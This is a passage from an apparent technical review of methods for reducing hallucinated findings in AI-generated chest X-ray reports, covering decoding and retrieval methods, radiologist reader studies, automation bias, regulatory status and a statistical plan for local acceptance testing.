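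Contrastive decoding leaves the model's parameters alone and changes its token scores as it writes. CCD, by Zhang and colleagues, takes its extra information from a separate image classifier that estimates the probability of 14 findings. For each new token:

1. The report model calculates its token scores twice, once with the normal prompt and once with a prompt that also lists the findings the classifier considers likely.
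2. The software averages the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities.
3. For a finding with classifier probability *s*, it calculates a correction of log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), limited to between −log 10 and log 10.
4. It adds half of this correction to the score of the matching token.

Suppose the next word could be "effusion" or "opacity", and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The odds for "effusion" are 9 to 1, and half of log 9 is log 3, so the correction triples its weight. The weight of "opacity" doesn't change, because a probability of 0.5 has no effect.

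| Token | Normal prompt | Prompt with the likely findings | After averaging | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "effusion" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| "opacity" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The last two columns are relative weights, which the software rescales into probabilities. "Effusion" was a third as likely as "opacity" before the correction and is about two and a half times as likely after it. Because the correction is limited, this step can change a token's weight by a factor of at most 3.2.

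The correction applies to the name of the finding, which is the same in "there is an effusion" and "no effusion". As written, the formula makes the model more likely to mention the finding but doesn't determine whether the report affirms or denies it. That depends on the prompt with the list of likely findings, which can mislead the model if the classifier is wrong.

On MIMIC-CXR, CCD raised MAIRA-2's RadGraph F1 from 16.2 to 19.0 and its CheXbert F1 over 14 labels from 10.6 to 16.0. With five decoding methods designed for general images, RadGraph F1 was between 13.7 and 16.4. On CheXpert Plus, CCD's gain was much smaller, from 14.3 to 14.9.

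The MAIRA-2 baseline was unusually weak because the model received only a frontal image. Bannur and colleagues reported a RadGraph score of 34.6 when it had its full set of inputs, and CCD may help less in that setting. The classifier was also trained on MIMIC-CXR and predicts the same 14 labels that CheXbert scores, which favours CCD in that comparison.

#### Changing the hidden states

LEAD, by contrast, changes the hidden states from which the model calculates its token scores. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, attached a small classifier for each finding to the image encoder and fed information from these classifiers into every layer of the language model:

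$$\text{new hidden state} = \text{old hidden state} + \text{scale} \times \text{gated correction}$$

The gate is a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the correction reaches each token. In principle, the correction can be strong for a word such as "edema" and weak for "the". Unlike CCD, LEAD requires training the report model further.

On CheXpert Plus, LEAD raised F1 from 0.274 to 0.346 and GREEN from 0.210 to 0.235. Putting the classifier's findings in the prompt raised them only to 0.291 and 0.218, so the changes inside the model contributed to the improvement. The F1 gain was smaller in smaller models, falling from 0.072 with eight billion parameters to 0.012 with four billion and 0.006 with two billion.

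In one example that the paper presents as a success, LEAD correctly reports an enlarged heart and an effusion that the original model missed. But it also describes the "interval removal" of a catheter, which the reference report does not mention and a single image cannot show.

### Retrieving reports of similar patients

Retrieval gives the model one or more existing reports of X-rays that resemble the new one. These reports can supply suitable wording for a rare finding, but they describe other patients. If a retrieved report mentions a pacemaker or a change since the last exam, the model may copy that detail into the new report.

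A retrieval system should match cases by their findings as well as by image similarity. In *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used RadGraph to find pairs of reports with matching facts, then trained a retriever on those pairs. Compared with other retrievers, theirs raised the generated reports' CheXbert F1 by up to 6.5% and RadGraph F1 by up to 2%.

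Retrieval can also increase hallucinations. Fan, Wang and colleagues measured this in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) while building RG-MVR. RG-MVR retrieves reports from its training set, reduces the influence of those the image does not support, and weighs them against the image for each case. Another part predicts whether the report should mention each finding, and then whether the finding is positive, negative or uncertain.

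| Version, tested on MIMIC-CXR | Recall | F1 | Hallucination rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.490 | 0.460 | 41.5% | 8.6% |
| Baseline with retrieval | 0.547 | 0.477 | 46.0% | 10.8% |
| Complete RG-MVR | 0.518 | 0.483 | 39.1% | 8.1% |

The hallucination rate here is computed automatically from disease labels, so it does not cover invented histories or comparisons. With retrieval alone, the model found more disease but also reported more disease that wasn't there. Only the complete system reduced both error rates, and it did so modestly.

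#### The external test of RG-MVR

Fan and colleagues then tested the system on 22 exams from a hospital in Dalian, China, using a model trained on the Boston data. Two physicians assessed the reports from the baseline and from RG-MVR. The results were:

| Reports with at least one | Baseline | RG-MVR | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or unsupported statement | 22 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 0.500 |
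| Unsupported comparison with an earlier exam | 20 of 22 | 9 of 22 | 0.001 |
| Unsupported statement about a device or procedure | 15 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 0.021 |

In only two exams did the baseline make an error while RG-MVR produced an error-free report, and the reverse never happened. If the systems were equally good, two such differences would favor the same system half the time, which is why the *P* value is 0.500.

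The drop in unsupported comparisons is much stronger evidence. Unlike the result for devices, it would remain significant after a correction for testing three outcomes, which the researchers did not make. Still, the baseline made unsupported statements about devices or procedures in 15 reports, although only three of the patients had a support device.

Neither system recognised disease reliably at the new hospital. CheXbert F1 was 0.099 for the baseline and 0.071 for RG-MVR, with wide confidence intervals that both included zero. When the researchers gave RG-MVR the correct labels from the reference reports, its F1 rose to 0.462 and its hallucination rate fell from 87.5% to 26.3%. These labels would not be available for a new patient, but the result suggests that the main problem was recognising the findings rather than describing them. The physicians noted omissions in all 22 cases for both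 systems.

The assessment was weak. Fan and colleagues could not confirm exactly which files the physicians had seen or whether the physicians knew which system had written each report. The physicians' notes on omissions were word-for-word identical in 21 of the 22 cases for each system. Two people working independently would rarely write identical notes, so their agreement adds little confidence. When clinicians annotated the same exams earlier, using different error definitions, they found incorrect or unsupported content in only 13 cases.

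### Choosing between training, decoding and later checks

The table compares these methods with flagging and reranking, which work on finished drafts.

| Method | Data needed | Access to the report model | Extra work per report | Evidence for radiology reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood calibration | Reference reports and a factual score | Parameters | None | Indirect, from text summaries |
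| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse reports | Parameters | None | Readers unaware of the model, 33 studies |
| Factual rewards | Reference reports or labels | Parameters | None | Mostly automatic scores; radiologists' labels for OraPO |
| CCD | A trained image classifier | Token scores | About twice the computation per token | Automatic scores |
| LEAD | Reports with disease labels | Parameters | Small added networks | Automatic scores |
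| Retrieval | A collection of reports | Prompt, or parameters for RG-MVR | A search and more text to process | Automatic scores; two physicians, 22 exams |
| Flagging | None for sampling; labelled drafts for a verifier | None for a text verifier | From one small model to ten extra drafts | Mostly automatic labels |
| Reranking | None for consensus; labelled drafts for a verifier | Control of sampling | 8 to 128 drafts in the studies above | Automatic scores |

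A hospital that buys a closed commercial model usually cannot retrain it or change its token scores, so it can only check the drafts and, if the product allows it, change the prompt. A developer with full access can pay for training once and then generate each report at the normal cost. For a busy hospital, that could be much cheaper than generating eight drafts per exam, as in *CCS*. However, training has to be repeated for each new report model, while a consensus rule can stay the same.

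The evidence is strongest for reducing comparisons with unseen exams. Human readers found fewer of these comparisons with preference training and with RG-MVR, and automatic counts found fewer after the training data was cleaned. For a developer who wants to fix only this error, cleaner data and a list of forbidden terms are simpler starting points. For false findings, such as an invented effusion, the evidence is mainly label scores, and OraPO shows that these scores can rise while the number of false findings also rises.

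Even after better training, a model does not show which of its statements are doubtful, so its reports still need flags. Developers also have to retest their checker after retraining the report model, because the retrained model may make different errors from the ones the checker was trained to find. The checker ReXTrust did worse than guessing on drafts from a different report model.

Training on a score also makes that score less useful for evaluation. If developers use GREEN as the training reward, a higher GREEN score may reflect better reports or just longer lists of normal findings. They need to evaluate the model with at least one measure not used in training, preferably radiologists' judgements of the images, and count false findings and omissions separately.

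## Judging a system with radiologists and real cases

In June 2026, Lim and colleagues compared five report-writing models with working radiologists. They judged the reports against the X-rays themselves and same-day CT scans, so an error in a reference report could not count in a model's favour.

### Five models in a Korean emergency department

The study covered 478 adults who came to a Korean emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025. All had a frontal chest X-ray and a chest CT on the same day. The models were AIRead, a commercial system from the Korean company Soombit.ai, and four open ones: MAIRA-2, MedGemma, MedVersa and Alibaba's Lingshu. Each generated a report from the X-ray alone.

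Three chest radiologists then rated the five drafts and the hospital's original report against the image. The reports came in random order, and the raters did not know who or what had written them. Each source received 1,434 ratings.

The raters used RADPEER, a scale that American radiologists use to review each other's work. Grade 2b is for a clinically significant miss that is understandable, and 3b, the worst grade, is for one that the reviewer considers unacceptable. All columns in the table except the first give percentages of ratings.

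| Source | Median words | 3b | 2b or 3b | Acceptable with at most minor edits | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 13.9 | 30.3 | 74.3 | 0.1 |
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3 | 20.3 | 84.5 | 0.3 |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8 | 27.9 | 71.4 | 5.4 |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5 | 36.8 | 65.6 | 17.4 |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9 | 38.4 | 63.7 | 12.3 |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0 | 57.1 | 41.1 | 11.0 |

The last column uses the study's narrow definition of hallucination, which excludes invented findings. Fluent writing did not indicate accuracy, since Lingshu's reports were among the clearest to read but had by far the most unacceptable misses.

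AIRead did better than the hospital's own radiologists, but the comparison has several weaknesses. One of the study's authors works for Soombit.ai. The original reports had a median length of five words, so the radiologists may have seen findings they did not write down. A strike by trainee doctors had also left senior radiologists covering emergency shifts on top of their normal work. On the other hand, some radiologists may have seen the CT before finalising the X-ray report, which would have helped them.

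The comparison between models also has weaknesses. No model received the reason for the examination or an earlier image, although MAIRA-2 can use both. The raters were used to short Korean reports, and AIRead wrote the shortest reports of the five. Hiding the source of each report probably did not fully work, because a 275-word draft from MedGemma is easy to tell from a colleague's five-word report.

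In a larger set of ratings, AI drafts did slightly worse than radiologists' reports. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a chest X-ray study in which raters accepted 70.5% of unedited AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, with 8,580 ratings of each. The AI reports had slightly higher rates of false positives (11.3% against 9.7%) and missed findings (18.5% against 17.8%). The 11.3% figure is uncertain because the count printed beside it works out to 17.8%.

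### What the CT scans add

A chest radiologist reviewed each patient's CT scan for 15 abnormalities, and a labelling program checked the reports for the same 15. The next table shows the four most useful comparisons. In each cell, the first number is how many real cases the reports mentioned, and the second is how many patients were wrongly reported to have the finding.

| Finding | Cases on CT | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma |
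|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 257 | 156 / 33 | 200 / 65 | 197 / 116 |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 87 / 7 | 138 / 22 | 145 / 69 |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 23 / 11 | 41 / 46 | 30 / 63 |
| Enlarged heart | 75 | 16 / 7 | 65 / 89 | 55 / 76 |
| Total | 646 | 282 / 58 | 444 / 222 | 427 / 324 |

AIRead reported 162 more real findings than the radiologists did, and 164 more false ones. A third of its positive statements about these four findings were wrong by this standard, although its hallucination rate was 0.3%. A hospital that read only the hallucination rate would not expect so many reports of enlarged hearts.

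The raters may have tolerated these statements because RADPEER mainly penalises misses and a false "enlarged heart" is often harmless. CT is also a harsh standard for an X-ray, because many small nodules on CT are invisible on an X-ray. About half the X-rays were taken with the beam passing from front to back, which makes the heart look bigger than it is. Some of the false findings may therefore be reasonable readings of the X-ray.

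There were too few cases with urgent findings to rank the radiologists and AI systems. Nine patients had a pneumothorax. The radiologists and AIRead each reported it in seven, MAIRA-2 in five, MedVersa in four, MedGemma in two and Lingshu in none. A result of seven out of nine is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 40% to 97%.

### Drafts in live practice

Lim and colleagues judged unedited drafts, but in practice a radiologist edits the draft and signs the result. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied this at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois, in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*. This is not the team that tested Jev. Their model drafted reports for X-rays of every part of the body. It received the current images, one earlier study, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name.

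The researchers compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote with a draft from the model and 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they started using it. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the model showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation.

Colleagues then reviewed 400 reports from each group without knowing which had been written with a draft. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy (*P* = 0.41). This does not prove the two groups were equally accurate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately with each other and rare serious errors would hardly show up in 400 reports. Radiologists later issued corrections for 17 reports written with a draft and 16 written without one. These counts are reassuring, but they include only errors that somebody noticed.

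The radiologists made a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest X-rays and 63 for other body parts. These counts don't separate corrections of errors from changes in style.

The Northwestern team also used the drafts to search for urgent pneumothoraces, without showing the alerts to doctors. Of 97,651 X-ray studies, 33 showed an unexpected pneumothorax that led the radiologist to contact the clinical team. The system flagged 24 of these (73%), typically within half a minute, while the radiologists made contact after a median of about 25 minutes. In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, and the draft reported no significant pneumothorax. Those drafts could have falsely reassured a doctor who acted on them before the radiologist's check.

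Radiologists chose when to use a draft, so the study was not randomised. The article lists no outside funder. Eight of its 14 authors reported patents or patent applications, so the team may have had a financial interest in the outcome.

#### The First Read study

On November 30, 2026, Aidoc announced results for First Read, its system for drafting reports on chest X-rays and CT scans. Specialist radiologists used a scale adapted from RADPEER to review more than 20,000 signed reports without knowing which ones had involved First Read (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026).

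| | Without First Read | With First Read | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant discrepancies, CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 45% |
| Significant discrepancies, chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 31% |

In absolute terms, this is about 20 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports. If the result holds up, it is the best sign so far that drafts can make signed reports more accurate, not just faster to write. But Aidoc makes First Read and calls the study preliminary. If radiologists used First Read more often for routine cases, or if the more careful radiologists adopted it first, part of the gap would not be due to the software. The results also cover only the signed reports, so they don't show how often the drafts were wrong.

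Smaller reader studies had similar results. Five radiologists who read 758 chest X-rays saved an average of 14 seconds per image with AIRead and became more sensitive to certain findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts averaged a quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own reports. A senior radiologist corrected both sets before release, so patients might have received similar reports either way.

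### Whether radiologists catch the errors in a draft

A draft can save time and still do harm if the radiologist accepts its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. Researchers can measure it directly by planting errors in drafts and counting how many remain in the final reports.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) came close to this kind of test with chest CT. GPT-4 turned the original reports of 20 scans into simulated AI drafts and added one to three errors to half of them. One radiologist and two trainees then wrote reports, starting either from a draft or from a standard template that describes a normal scan. Another radiologist counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

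| | Draft | Normal template |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 30 | 29 |
| Significant errors per report | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Median reporting time | 435 seconds | 573 seconds |

The difference in errors was not statistically significant, and the rates correspond to only about eight errors in one group and 11 in the other. The experiment also favoured the drafts. Apart from the planted errors, they contained the original radiologist's findings, whereas readers with the template had to find every abnormality themselves. The software highlighted all abnormal findings in a draft, true or false, which drew attention to invented ones but not to omissions. Acosta and colleagues did not report how many planted errors the readers removed. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.

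*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a text-only experiment in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and wrong-side errors in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, other radiologists and trainees 80.0%, and GPT-4 82.7%. These readers were only looking for errors, so a radiologist working through a long list of patients may find fewer.

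The catch rate falls much further when a wrong suggestion concerns the image itself. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

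| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience offered more protection against the software's mistakes in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the software marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers called 7 of 30 scans unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. The very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

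Wrong reassurance from an AI is also harmful. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed an abnormality. For these missed abnormalities, radiologists without the AI had a sensitivity 32% higher than those who used it. An abnormality missed by the AI is the closest parallel to a draft report that falsely rules out a pneumothorax.

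All of these experiments used a category or a mark on the image. A full written draft may be more persuasive because it reads like a colleague's work, or less persuasive because the radiologist has to go through it sentence by sentence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that doctors reading chest X-rays also followed wrong advice, even when the researchers told them the system was unreliable. A warning label on the draft is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent this.

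How often radiologists catch errors matters as much as the quality of the draft. Sharma and colleagues found critical errors in 4.6% of MAIRA-X's reports. If radiologists caught 80% of such errors, as in the text-only experiment, about 0.9% of the signed reports would still contain one. If they caught only 20%, roughly the rate for the least experienced mammogram readers, the figure would be 3.7%, higher than the 3.0% Sharma and colleagues found in reports written by radiologists themselves.

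Outside radiology experiments, healthcare professionals who used generative AI for documentation said they verified about 70% of the drafted content on average, according to the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*. Respondents checked less when they had more trust in the tools and more when they had already seen errors.

### Beyond chest X-rays

The Northwestern study included 2,189 drafts for X-rays of other body parts, mostly bones and joints. Radiologists saved time on these too, but rewrote about twice as much of each draft as they did for chest X-rays.

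For brain MRI, *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* tested a simpler task. The language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested an impression from the written findings, without the images, and radiologists could then change their own diagnosis. They did so in 128 of 500 cases, correctly in 104 and wrongly in 24. The counts imply that accuracy rose from 77% to 93%. Junior radiologists changed their diagnosis more often than senior ones (30% versus 21%).

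That is a large gain, but the findings in the test came from reports written by radiologists. A model that reads the scan itself could get the findings wrong before it drafts the report, and this experiment would not detect those errors. Apart from Aidoc's announcement, the evidence on complete drafts for CT comes from small studies, such as the one with 20 simulated cases.

The age of the models also limits this evidence. MAIRA-2 and MedVersa date from 2024, MedGemma and Lingshu from 2025, and the Northwestern model was in use in 2023. First Read is the only system here with clinical results from late 2026. Newer models may make fewer errors, but radiologists who trust them more may also catch fewer of the remaining errors.

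### No clinical test of calibration or reranking alone

These clinical studies compare one complete system with another, or radiologists with and without a draft, so none of them isolates the effect of calibration or reranking. AIRead's low hallucination rate could come from cleaner training reports, from a filter, or from writing ten words instead of 275.

Radiologists have evaluated the methods in the earlier sections only in offline tests. Raters scored 50 of ConRad's reports, and the CLARITY radiologists judged the reports in conformal sets, but no patient's signed report depended on the result. Even a well-calibrated warning may change little if the reader ignores it, as the clinicians who tested flags for Bedi and colleagues often seemed to do.

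A direct test would keep the report model fixed and randomly assign each examination to a plain draft, a draft with confidence flags or a reranked draft. Reviewers would count significant errors in the signed reports. If 2% of signed reports contained such an error and the flags halved that rate, the researchers would need about 2,300 reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

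### Regulatory status

South Korea has approved AIRead-CXR, the commercial chest X-ray version of AIRead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave breakthrough device designations to two systems that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita CXR in March 2026 and First Read in June.

A breakthrough designation speeds up the FDA's work with a company on a promising device, but it is not a clearance and does not allow the company to sell the device for routine care. Aidoc (2026) stated in its announcement that First Read was for investigational use only and that the designation covered four life-threatening findings, although the software analyses chest X-rays more broadly. The designation does not extend to CT, where First Read had its largest reported benefit. At the end of November, Imaging Technology News still described the system as investigational.

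Even an approved system would need a local test, because the regulator's evidence comes from other hospitals' patients.

### A local acceptance test

A hospital can test a system on its own patients' cases before using the drafts in care. It runs the software silently, as Northwestern did with its pneumothorax alerts, and has radiologists review a sample of the reports.

#### Fixing the error definition

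The hospital should write down what counts as an error before anyone reads a draft, because "clinically significant" is too vague by itself. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Corbière et al., 2025), radiologists sorted reports into those with significant errors, minor errors or none, but their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is none.

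Rules with examples, such as the size limits for nodules that Baharoon and colleagues drew up, help radiologists label reports. Two radiologists should label each report independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The hospital should keep all the labels and count false statements, unsupported statements and omissions separately.

#### Choosing the cases

The main sample should be random, with one examination per patient, and should include portable X-rays and examinations from night shifts and intensive care. A random sample will contain few emergencies. At Northwestern's rate of 33 urgent, unexpected pneumothoraces in 97,651 studies, a sample of 300 would most likely contain none.

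The hospital therefore needs a second set of archived cases with findings that a draft must not miss. Even if the system reports every pneumothorax in a set of 60, its true miss rate could still be almost 5%. The hospital should keep these results separate from those of the random sample, because combining them would distort the overall error rate.

#### Reviewing against the image

Each reviewer should look at the X-ray and note the findings before opening the draft, to avoid the influence that the mammography experiment measured. The sample should also include the hospital's own signed reports for the same patients, in the same format and without names. Without this baseline, nobody can tell whether a 4% error rate is worse than current practice. At three minutes per report, two radiologists would each spend 15 hours on 300 drafts and another 15 hours on the signed reports.

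#### How much 300 reports can prove

Suppose the reviewers find no significant false statement in 300 randomly chosen reports. The true rate need not be zero. If a share *p* of all the system's reports contained one, the probability of finding none in *n* reports would be

$$(1-p)^n$$

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% would therefore produce a clean sample about once in 20 tries. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

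$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

At a hospital that produces 50,000 reports a year, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 500 reports with a significant false statement. The limit rises quickly if the sample is not clean:

| Reports with a significant false statement, out of 300 | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

The hospital would need about 3,000 reports without a single such error to rule out a rate above 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between MAIRA-X's critical error rate (4.6%) and radiologists' (3.0%), it would need about 2,200 AI-generated reports and 2,200 written by radiologists. The hospital can reject a bad system with 300 reports, but it would need a larger sample to show that a good system is as safe as a radiologist.

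#### Setting thresholds and testing the radiologists

If the system flags or withholds sentences, the hospital should reset the threshold for doing so using local cases. These must be different from the cases in the acceptance test. Otherwise the threshold will fit the test sample, and the measured error rate will probably be too low.

In the next stage, radiologists can read archived cases, where a missed error won't harm a patient. The hospital mixes drafts containing planted errors with correct drafts, then counts how many errors remain in the reports the radiologists would have signed. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, including abnormalities reported as normal and findings placed on the wrong side. Showing flags in only half the cases would also test whether the flags help.

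#### Monitoring after the start

Once the drafts are in use, the hospital can review 100 random reports a month. Suppose 1% of drafts in the acceptance test contained a significant false statement, and the hospital investigates whenever it finds four or more such drafts in a month. If the rate stayed at 1%, this rule would raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the rule would catch it in the first month about 74% of the time. The hospital would also need a new test, even without an alarm, after a change in the model version, the X-ray machine or the mix of patients.

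Software can also track how much radiologists change each draft, with almost no extra work. Northwestern logged every draft and every signed report for this comparison. But edits may drop because the drafts have improved or because radiologists have stopped checking them. Only the monthly review against the images can show which explanation is right.
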